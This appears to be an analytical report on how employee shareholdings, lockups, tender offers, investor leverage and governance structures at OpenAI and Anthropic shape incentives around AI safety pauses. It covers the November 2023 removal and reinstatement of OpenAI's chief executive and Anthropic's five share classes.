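A listing creates a market for the shares, but lockup agreements keep insiders from selling most of theirs at first. Banks ask for these agreements because heavy selling by employees and early investors could push down the price just after the public has bought shares.

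### What a pause costs one employee

A hypothetical engineer has $400,000 in savings and 40,000 vested shares in her employer. The shares trade at $100, so she has $4 million in stock that she can't sell until March. Another 20,000 shares will vest over the next two years. In January the company considers a long safety pause, which she expects to lower the share price by 20%.

If the price is still down in March, her vested shares will be worth $800,000 less, a loss of 18% of her current wealth. Her unvested shares will lose another $400,000. If she had sold three-quarters of her vested shares a year earlier at $100 each, the fall would cost her only $200,000 on the rest, or less than 5% of her wealth.

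The gain in her own safety is unlikely to make up the difference. US regulators typically value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they weigh the cost of safety rules. At that value, a pause would have to lower her chance of dying by about 9 percentage points to be worth $1.2 million to her. She may well support it anyway, because she cares about other people or because, at her level of wealth, she values her own life at more than the regulators' figure. A six-week delay that lowered the price by 1.1%, as in the earlier estimate, would cost her only $66,000.

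But she can't decide on a pause by herself. If her support raises the chance of a pause by one percentage point, it costs her an expected $12,000. If she resigns in protest, she is certain to lose $2 million of unvested shares. Her shares therefore discourage her from quitting much more than from arguing for caution in a meeting, unless she fears that arguing will get her fired. A senior scientist whose opinion might settle the matter could lose a lot of money just by supporting a pause.

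### Tender offers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies let employees sell some shares while they were private. The table gives the main offers according to press reports at the time.

| Company | Date | Valuation | Buyers, size or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early 2024 | About $86 billion | Investors led by Thrive Capital |
| OpenAI | Late 2024 | $157 billion | SoftBank bought up to about $1.5 billion |
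| Anthropic | Spring 2025 | $61.5 billion | Employees with two years' service could sell up to 20% of their holdings, and no more than $2 million each |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | $500 billion | Holders of more than two years' standing sold about $6.6 billion; the company had approved $10.3 billion |
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | $350 billion | Employees sold less than investors wanted to buy |

The first of these was already in preparation in November 2023, when the removal of OpenAI's chief executive put it in doubt.

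Limits like those in Anthropic's 2025 offer keep most of an employee's wealth tied to the company. An employee with $5 million in shares could have sold $1 million, or 20%, while one with $50 million could have sold only $2 million, or 4%. The early employees with the most influence could therefore sell the smallest fraction of their holdings.

In the two latest offers, however, employees could have sold more shares than they did. They had good financial reasons to wait, since people who sold at Anthropic's 2025 price missed an enormous rise. Some employees chose to keep most of their wealth in the company, and they are probably the ones most confident in its growth. If they oppose a pause, their optimism may be part of the reason, along with their shares.

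### Why private share prices are weak evidence

Tender offers often reuse the valuation from the latest funding round, so their prices can't show whether, for example, OpenAI's shares lost value after its training pauses. Anthropic's offer valued the company at $350 billion, the same as its February 2026 round before the $30 billion of new money brought the valuation to $380 billion. OpenAI's late 2024 offer also used the valuation from its previous round.

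Between tender offers, brokers match a small number of private buyers and sellers. MSCI's *Private Company Insights* reports that its composite price for Anthropic rose 29% in the 90 days to 3 August 2026, and that the volume of bids and offers reached a record in the second quarter. Those 90 days included the May funding round, which valued Anthropic at two and a half times its February valuation. Because the composite price rose much less than that, private buyers must either have been paying far more than the February price by early May or have been slow to raise what they paid after the round. The 29% rise is consistent with either, and it can't be used to measure how buyers responded to one safety decision.

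Many bids also fail because the company can refuse to approve the transfer. Some investors try to get around this by buying into a fund that already owns shares, or into a second fund that owns part of the first. OpenAI warned in August 2025 that it might not recognize such unauthorized deals and that the buyers could end up with nothing.

The layers also distort the price. Suppose a fund buys shares at $60 and sells interests in them at a 10% markup, and a second fund resells those interests at a further 5% markup. The final buyer pays $69.30 a share. If a broker multiplies both prices by 16 billion shares, the company's apparent value rises from $960 billion to $1.11 trillion, though nobody has changed their opinion of its prospects. The funds may also take a share of any profit, so a buyer who agrees to these terms could be very optimistic or badly informed.

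Pessimists have less influence on the price of private shares than on the price of listed ones. An investor who thinks a listed company is overvalued can borrow its shares, sell them and buy them back later if the price falls, but this is close to impossible with private shares. Investors in funding rounds also often get preferred shares, which pay out before employees' ordinary shares if the company fails, yet the headline valuation is calculated as if all shares were worth the same. After a frightening accident, ordinary shares might lose much more value than preferred ones.

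A private valuation can make employees feel rich for a year or more before they know what they will eventually get for their shares. If a pause comes shortly before a tender offer, they may fear losing the price they expected, even though nobody had promised to pay it.

### OpenAI's exit terms

A private company that controls sales of its shares can also use that control to discourage criticism. On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticizing the company and from revealing that the restriction existed. Employees who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose equity they had already earned.

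OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement for departing employees restricted them far more than ordinary vesting, which gives people a reason to stay but lets them keep the shares they have earned and speak freely after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in 2024 over safety concerns, refused to sign. He said the equity he put at risk made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman responded the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. On 22 May, Vox published papers that made his account harder to accept. Documents for the entity that held employees' equity, some signed by Altman, gave the company broad powers to cancel equity or keep former employees out of tender offers. Altman may have signed without reading the relevant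 clauses, but someone had included them deliberately. Other papers showed that OpenAI had pressed people to sign quickly.

The threat to exclude people from tender offers was nearly as serious as the threat to cancel their equity, because former employees had almost no other way to sell their shares. CNBC reported that in some offers OpenAI had capped sales at $10 million for each current employee and $2 million for each former employee.

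OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report. It told former employees it would not cancel vested equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company. It later said current and former employees would face the same limits in tender offers. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

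Dropping the threat did not make employees feel free to speak. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers signed an open letter that asked companies not to punish criticism about risks, including by interfering with vested equity. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI, who had jobs and presumably unvested shares to lose, all withheld their names.

### Anthropic's lockup

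Most of Anthropic's insiders could not sell freely when the company listed. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), lockup agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares that Anthropic may have to issue later. Under the final prospectus, the restrictions end in stages.

| Date | Maximum newly available for sale |
|---|---|
| First trading day | 315 million shares of employees, former employees, consultants and directors other than the founders |
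| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| Later in 2027 | Further releases after each earnings report |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) explains that the first release let the group sell no more than 10% of its locked holdings. The group must therefore have about 3.15 billion locked shares and awards in all. EconoTimes describes the shares released later, up to February, as "other restricted shares", which suggests that those due on 15 December belong largely to outside investors. This fits the report in ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

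The 15 December lockup release could still affect employees through the share price. Buyers in the offering took 1.127 billion shares, and insiders could sell up to 315 million more from the first day. The release would add another 303 million, increasing that supply by about a fifth. EconoTimes notes that holders don't have to sell, and that Anthropic is expected to join FTSE Russell's indexes on 21 December, which would bring in buyers. If Anthropic announced another safety decision that week, an event study would have to separate its effect from those of the lockup release and the index inclusion.

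A staggered release spreads employees' selling over several dates, so the price on any one date matters less to them. If the invented engineer can sell a fifth of her vested shares on each of five dates, and a 20% fall affects only the first, she loses $160,000 instead of $800,000. This should make her more tolerant of a short delay that investors soon forget. But if the price never recovers, staggering doesn't reduce her loss, and she is also exposed to anything else that lowers the price before the last date. Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, illustrates this risk. Its shares fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

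The schedule also gives employees a reason to care about several consecutive sets of results. A developer that delays a model in one quarter may report weaker sales in the next, just before employees can sell more shares. These dates could affect decisions even when nobody mentions them, as in the research on executives' vesting. If Anthropic extends its current training delay in January, its employees will hear about it shortly before many of them can first sell most of their shares.

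Employees might have less reason to watch the price if they could not choose when to sell. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic considered making ordinary employees use preset trading plans. These fix the timing and size of sales in advance, mainly to prevent trading on inside information. If a plan sold a few shares every month, a six-week fall in the price would hardly matter, but a plan with one large sale would make the price on that day matter even more.

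### Founders' sales and pledges

Anthropic's seven founders could sell shares before anyone else. Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, by the calculation in Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

Anthropic's founders sold only about 1.4% of their holdings, at the offer price, before the shares had started trading. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) wrongly gives the impression that they sold because the price was falling after the listing. The $280 million from the sale is enough for each of them to live on comfortably whatever happens to Anthropic. If they resist a pause, the reason is therefore less likely to be a need for income than ambition, loyalty, fear of rivals or what they hope to do with the rest of the money.

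They still hold many shares. Tangermann reports that they may sell up to 29% of their holdings, worth about $40 billion at the offer price, after Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results.

The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that these pledges are voluntary and revocable according to the prospectus, and that the timing and recipients remain uncertain. If the founders keep these pledges, they will personally lose much less from a pause. An average founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a 20% fall would reduce their value by $4 billion, of which $3.2 billion would have gone to charity.

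That may not make a founder much more willing to accept the loss. Someone who expects to save lives with the money could mind losing $3.2 billion of donations more than losing a larger personal fortune. The same is true of employees who plan to donate. ABC News reports that Anthropic matches their gifts of shares with shares of its own, which gives them another reason to care about the price. Planning to give the money away can replace a selfish reason for wanting a high price with a generous one, which is harder to argue against.

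Senior managers who aren't founders have begun selling too. On 27 November Rao exercised options on 830,000 shares and sold them for about $75 million. On Monday, the next trading day, Anthropic publicized its training delay and the shares rose 16%. He would have received about $13 million more at that day's closing price. How much an employee makes from a sale can therefore depend heavily on whether it comes before or after an announcement. People sell shares to spread their risk or pay taxes, so the sale isn't evidence of what Rao thought of the delay.

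### Does wealth keep employees quiet?

An employee with a large unsold stake has a financial reason not to say anything that might lower its value. Once she has sold it, she can afford to quit and criticize the company.

In the best-known resignation of 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for four months and that employees' shares began to vest after six. "I left before any of my equity vested," he said, adding that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. Giving up the shares made his warning more credible, because he no longer had an obvious financial motive to exaggerate the power of the company's models.

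Coxon's case shows that unvested shares don't stop everyone. He still had equity from his previous job at OpenAI, which may have made the sacrifice easier, although OpenAI was private and he may not have been able to sell the equity. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was concerned about what pressure to race would lead to.

Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. They may have waited until they could afford to leave, or it may have taken them that long to become worried.

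Some people criticize their employer without leaving. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. But a well-known researcher whom rivals would gladly hire risks less by speaking out than a new engineer does. The employees who told Axios in November that their companies' strongest models might be too dangerous to release spoke anonymously.

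Growth may have changed Anthropic's culture as much as money has. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its focus on safety as it expanded. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, but the company now has more than 5,000 people. Anthropic told her it remained true to its vision of putting safety first. Five sources can't represent a workforce of that size, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed. Hiring thousands of people this quickly would probably have made the culture hard to preserve even if the company had paid them entirely in cash.

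Resignations alone can't show how strongly shares discourage dissent, because employees who keep quiet to protect their money leave no public record. A better test would compare similar employees whose shares vested, on dates set years earlier, just before or just after a safety dispute. If shares discourage dissent, those who had already received and sold theirs should criticize the company more often. The test would need to measure criticism as well as departures, since newly rich people also quit to travel or start companies.

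Anthropic's releases in spring 2027 will let many more employees cash out. Some may use their financial independence to argue for caution inside the company. Others may leave, as inventors did more often after the stock market listings that Bernstein studied. The early employees have the most money and often joined because of safety. If they go, the company may face more outspoken critics from outside, and its decisions may fall to newer colleagues who have yet to earn most of their shares.

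## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board reinstated its chief executive within five days of dismissing him, under pressure from a cloud partner, a group of investors and nearly the whole staff. The directors had not held back a model or slowed any work, so the episode is better evidence of who holds power at a developer than of how investors treat caution. People nonetheless often cite it as proof that a board can't put safety ahead of money.

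### Five days

A nonprofit controlled the for-profit company that owned OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The independent directors held no equity. Microsoft and the other investors had no board seats and no say in who ran the company (Kahn, 2023, *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*). Microsoft could veto mergers and changes to the company's structure, according to the technology news site GeekWire, which read more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

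At noon in California on Friday, 17 November, four directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research center. OpenAI (2023) announced that they had done so because Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. She phoned Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, 10 to 15 minutes before they told Altman. The directors also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. He had resigned by that night, along with the head of research and several other researchers.

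On Saturday the directors discussed bringing Altman back, while Microsoft's lawyers prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. The talks failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

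OpenAI's employees began signing an open letter on Monday. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces its demands, which were that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had a position for everyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that a copy obtained by the Associated Press already had the names of most of the company's 770 employees. By Tuesday at least 725 had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023), and the final count was 745, or 97%. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to dismiss Altman, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

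Late on Tuesday the two sides settled. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of D'Angelo, the economist Larry Summers, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation of the events.

### What each group could do, and what it got

Microsoft had the most power. It had paid only a fraction of the $13 billion or more it had promised OpenAI, according to a Semafor report that Kahn cites. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022. It trained and ran all its models on Microsoft's computers, and a worldwide shortage of AI chips would have made it hard to move. Microsoft could have withheld the money or access to the computers, and Kahn points out that it could have done great damage before OpenAI's lawyers got to court.

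Nadella made neither threat in public. He twice promised to continue the partnership, and on Sunday he also offered jobs. He may not have needed to say more, since everyone involved knew that Microsoft was funding OpenAI. Murati testified that Altman told her in 2022 that OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to secure Microsoft's next investment. In her notes from the time, she described this as the most frequently cited goal inside the company.

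Besides Altman's return, Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer, Altman and Taylor told staff. It also had some say in choosing the directors. During Tuesday's negotiations, Altman texted Nadella and two other Microsoft executives to ask what they thought of various candidates. According to a later GeekWire report on Nadella's testimony, he objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had sat on Amazon's board, because of their ties to competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he suggested, joined the board in March 2024. Nadella said that OpenAI's people had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. OpenAI did ignore some of Microsoft's advice. Summers got a seat even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called giving him so much influence "too risky".

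The other investors, such as Thrive Capital, Sequoia and Khosla Ventures, had much less to withhold, but some of them were about to buy employees' stakes in the tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. SemiAnalysis estimated that the sale was worth $10 million or more to each key employee. The investors' threat to pull out gave employees a reason to want Altman back. The investors gained no board seat or new rights, but they got the chief executive they preferred, and the sale went ahead early in 2024.

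Employees could leave, and they got most of what they asked for. However, one of the directors they wanted removed stayed, and of the two new directors they had suggested, only Taylor joined the board.

### How the job offer made the threat credible

A threat to resign is weak if the person who makes it would lose a great deal by carrying it out. A hypothetical employee might have a $5 million stake that she would lose by resigning and that would become worthless if most of her colleagues resigned. Unless another job would replace the stake, she wants to do whatever the others do. She may sign a letter threatening to resign, but when the deadline comes, she and her colleagues will each wonder whether the others were bluffing.

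If Microsoft promises to match her stake, she can leave and have $5 million whatever her colleagues do, whereas if she stays, she has it only if they stay too. Leaving is never the worse choice, so the directors can no longer hope that the staff will back down.

Microsoft was prepared to pay to take on OpenAI's staff. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that it had put the cost, including their unvested equity, at roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million per employee. The people signing on Monday didn't know this figure, and some may have doubted that such a large company would match everything they had. But they knew that Microsoft had the computers they would need. Nadella's first statement on Friday had also mentioned an agreement with "full access to everything we need", so the new team would not have had to start from nothing.

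Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff also weakened the directors' best argument for holding out. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A director who thought that OpenAI was becoming dangerous might well have accepted its collapse if the staff had scattered among a dozen start-ups. But if they all moved to Microsoft, they would continue the same research outside the nonprofit's control.

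At least one employee signed the letter out of concern for safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for advanced AI, told the jury in Musk's case that she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, Sarkari Forms reports. The total number of signatures therefore includes both people worried about safety and people worried about their shares.

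Nadella testified that hiring everyone was "definitely not my preferred thing". He was afraid that they would go to a competitor. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He may have made the offer mainly to protect Microsoft, but it still strengthened the employees' position.

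The 745 employees who threatened to leave did not have to follow through, so we can't know how many would have gone. Altman wrote afterward that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

### Microsoft's share price

Microsoft's shareholders had little chance to trade while the outcome was most in doubt. The board announced Altman's removal in the last hour of Friday's trading in New York, and news that Microsoft was hiring him came a few hours before the market opened on Monday (Fortune, 2023).

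| Session | Closing price | Change | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | $376.17 | | Last close before the removal |
| 17 November | $369.85 | −1.7% | Board dismisses Altman |
| 20 November | $377.44 | +2.1% | Microsoft's job offer; employees' letter |
| 21 November | $373.07 | −1.2% | Talks continue |
| 22 November | $377.85 | +1.3% | Altman's return, agreed overnight |

Microsoft's shares closed at a record on Monday, but they beat the Nasdaq Composite, which rose by about 1%, by only roughly one percentage point. A difference of that size is well within the range of an ordinary day, so it is hard to interpret as approval of Nadella, as some commentators did. Friday's fall took about $47 billion off Microsoft's value, more than half the value investors were about to place on the whole of OpenAI. Microsoft owned less than half of OpenAI, so the loss exceeded the value of its stake at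 that valuation. Either shareholders also feared for Microsoft's AI products, or much of the fall was unrelated to Altman's removal. By Wednesday the shares were 0.4% higher than before the removal.

### Was it a safety decision?

The board's statement did not mention a dangerous model or a disagreement about risk. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the removal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had accurately described their reasons and acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

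OpenAI published only this summary, and the two members of the committee that oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. This is reason for some caution about the conclusion that favored him. There is less reason to doubt the finding on safety, because it is consistent with the old board's own statement.

Toner gave more detail on a podcast in May 2024. She said that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release or disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had brought the directors screenshots of what they considered lying and manipulation.

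Depositions and testimony in Musk's case, which went to trial in the spring of 2026, support parts of this account. McCauley and Toner both testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. McCauley said the board was concerned about lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior managers, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and added, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She also said that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board, after Toner published a paper that implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety (*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", in testimony quoted by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief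 says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever testified that he had feared OpenAI could be "destroyed", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Altman denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying". He has described ChatGPT's release as a research preview that used existing technology, and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

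The allegation most closely related to a safety decision concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified that no board could accept such conduct, but lawyers had asked him to assume that the allegation was true.

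Elon Musk's complaint accused Microsoft and Altman of using their positions "to force a majority of OpenAI, Inc.'s Board to resign", in the text published by HackerNoon. The court never decided whether they had. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, Fortune (2026) reports. According to Tom's Hardware, she suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact. The exhibits remain useful, but Musk's lawyers chose many of them to support his case.

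These accounts conflict less than they seem to. WilmerHale found that no worry about a particular product led to the removal. McCauley and Toner described directors who could not rely on what Altman told them, and directors who don't know what a company is releasing can't judge whether it is safe. The directors were trying to keep their ability to make safety decisions later. The removal was not itself a safety decision in the sense used so far, because its main purpose was not to reduce a harm from AI. Investors and employees were reacting to the loss of a successful chief executive whose removal nobody had properly explained to them, which is quite different from reacting to a delayed model.

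### Why the board gave way

At most, the case shows that formal authority failed when investors and staff could leave together. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder vote overturned their decision. They reversed it because they would otherwise have controlled a company with almost no staff, whose main supplier employed its former researchers.

Either threat would have been weaker alone. If Microsoft had cut off funding while employees supported the board, OpenAI could have looked for another backer, and several large companies would have paid a lot for its researchers. If the employees had left without a company to supply computing power, they would have spent months raising money and finding chips. Altman has said of the board's power to dismiss him that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure (California Insider).

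The board may instead have failed because it communicated poorly. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected the decision to destabilize the company. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear reason from them even afterward. If the directors had published on Friday what Toner said six months later, some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter, and Microsoft might have hesitated to hire Altman. A better-prepared board could plausibly have won, but Microsoft would still have had the same reasons to keep the researchers from joining its competitors.

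Loyalty to Altman also mattered. Brockman and several researchers resigned on Friday, two days before Microsoft announced any jobs, so money doesn't explain those first resignations well. Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees were promising to follow. The motives of those who later signed the letter are harder to determine. Toner said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman, and anyone who hadn't signed would have stood out once most of the company had.

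Other employees may have distrusted the board. In their letter, employees accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", and someone could believe that without admiring Altman or owning shares. By Monday the directors had appointed their second interim chief executive in three days. This explanation best fits Sutskever's reversal, since he had complained about Altman's conduct himself but still decided that the board's course was worse.

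Employees could have signed the letter out of financial interest, loyalty or distrust, and the fact that 97% signed doesn't show how much each motive mattered. Money would be the obvious explanation if only those with large stakes had signed. But the signers included people who had joined too recently to sell in the tender offer, so loyalty and distrust must account for a good part of the support. Microsoft's offer and the threat to the share sale made it easier to act on those feelings and harder to ignore them.

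A board would probably meet much less resistance than OpenAI's did if it ordered a three-month delay and explained why, particularly if the chief executive agreed. Employees would keep their jobs, their leader and most of the value of their shares, and no partner would have reason to spend $25 billion on hiring them. The events of November 2023 are most relevant when the chief executive opposes the delay. A board's final means of enforcing its orders is to dismiss him, and OpenAI's directors couldn't make a dismissal last.

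## What investors can compel, and the structures built to resist them

Investors who dislike a safety delay can make it expensive, but they have few legal means of forbidding it, and some developers have removed most of those. OpenAI's directors were in nearly the opposite position in 2023, when they had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive but ended up having to reinstate him.

### What directors owe shareholders

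Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. Under Delaware law, the board of directors runs the company or appoints the managers who do. Shareholders elect directors and vote on a few major matters, such as mergers, but even a majority of them can't order the board to release a model.

Shareholders can sue directors who neglect their duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act for the company rather than themselves. But courts apply the business judgment rule, so they don't assess whether a decision was wise. They presume that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, unless the shareholder shows otherwise.

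Shlensky v. Wrigley, an Illinois case from 1968, shows how much freedom courts can give directors. The Chicago Cubs were losing money, and their president refused to install lights for night games, which other teams played. A shareholder sued, claiming that the president cared more about keeping baseball a daytime sport and protecting the neighborhood than about profit. The court refused to intervene, noting that a decline in the neighborhood might eventually hurt the team too. An AI developer's board that approved a three-month delay after reviewing the test results and the expected cost would have a much stronger defense.

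A 2010 Delaware case shows the rule's limit. The judge struck down some of the defenses that the directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, to preserve the site's culture of public service. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company can't openly pursue a purpose that permanently gives up shareholder value.

In the earlier example, a delay cost shareholders $15 billion, saved them an expected $5 billion and spared society $50 billion of expected harm. If a director of an ordinary company writes in the minutes that the delay will make shareholders $10 billion poorer and that she supports it for the public's sake, a lawyer could use that statement against her. If she writes instead that an accident could bring lawsuits, new regulation and a loss of customers, she is almost certainly safe legally, because nobody can prove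 her estimate wrong. Ordinary company law therefore rarely prevents a delay, though it encourages directors to give commercial reasons for one.

The law also does not require directors to consider the other investments of shareholders who own stock across the whole market. In McRitchie v. Zuckerberg, a Meta shareholder argued that the directors should consider how the company's conduct affected his other investments. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors serve shareholders as owners of that particular company.

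### What public benefit status adds

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

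At a PBC, the director in the example can write her first version of the minutes. She meets her duty if she is informed, has no conflict of interest and makes a choice that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Since 2020, owning the company's shares has not by itself counted as a conflict.

But the same protection covers a colleague who votes to release the model immediately. He can argue that patients and businesses need it, that a less careful rival would otherwise win, or that shareholders' $10 billion matters more than an uncertain estimate of harm. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, so a court would struggle to find that he had balanced them wrongly.

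The people an accident would harm can't sue under the statute to enforce that balance, but shareholders of a listed company can if together they own 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic had sold shares at $83, so about 24,100 shares would have been enough. A fund worried about safety could easily afford that, but so could a fund that wanted faster releases, and both would have to meet the same difficult standard. Directors are normally protected from paying damages for a poor balance, so the most either fund could realistically hope for is a court order.

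A PBC must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, and Anthropic does so annually. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against five aims, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with comments from its outside trustees. Anthropic discloses more than the law requires, but it chose the measures itself.

Public benefit status probably matters most when someone wants to buy the company. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell it for cash, they must seek the best price they can get. The directors of a public benefit corporation could accept less from a buyer they trusted to restrict access to dangerous models. They could lawfully do this even if every outside shareholder preferred the higher bid, provided the charter gave those shareholders no way to replace them.

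### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's charter goes much further than the statute. It separates the right to profits from the right to choose directors and divides both among five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
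| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
| A | The public, founders, employees and earlier investors | Yes | Together, 49.9% of the general vote |

Anthropic planned the founders' supervoting share class partly to protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the change. People who bought shares in November accepted the result.

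The founders also own ordinary Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. There are perhaps nine billion Class A shares in all, so the founders control nearly a fifth of that class's votes and almost 60% of the general vote. They could each give away 98% of their stock and together still hold 50.1% of the general vote.

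That majority depends on the founders agreeing. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Public shareholders could then decide the outcome, and a bitter dispute over a safety delay is one of the more likely reasons the founders would disagree. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

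Class N shares generally become Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so if Amazon sold its stake, the buyers would get the votes that Amazon lacks. This would make little difference while the founders have their majority, but could matter a lot after they leave.

### Who can order or end a delay

A shareholder vote can't do either. Even if every Class A holder voted together, they would fall short of a majority, and even a win would get them only three of the seven directors.

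Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). Sharma, who advises standards bodies on AI, identifies one exception, which applies when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already create similar risks. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the risk report.

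This exception matters because it covers the argument managers are most likely to use in a race. The trust can refuse to approve a report that rests on it. But the rule is part of a voluntary policy, which Anthropic has rewritten before, and managers could try to present their case so that it relies mainly on their own safeguards.

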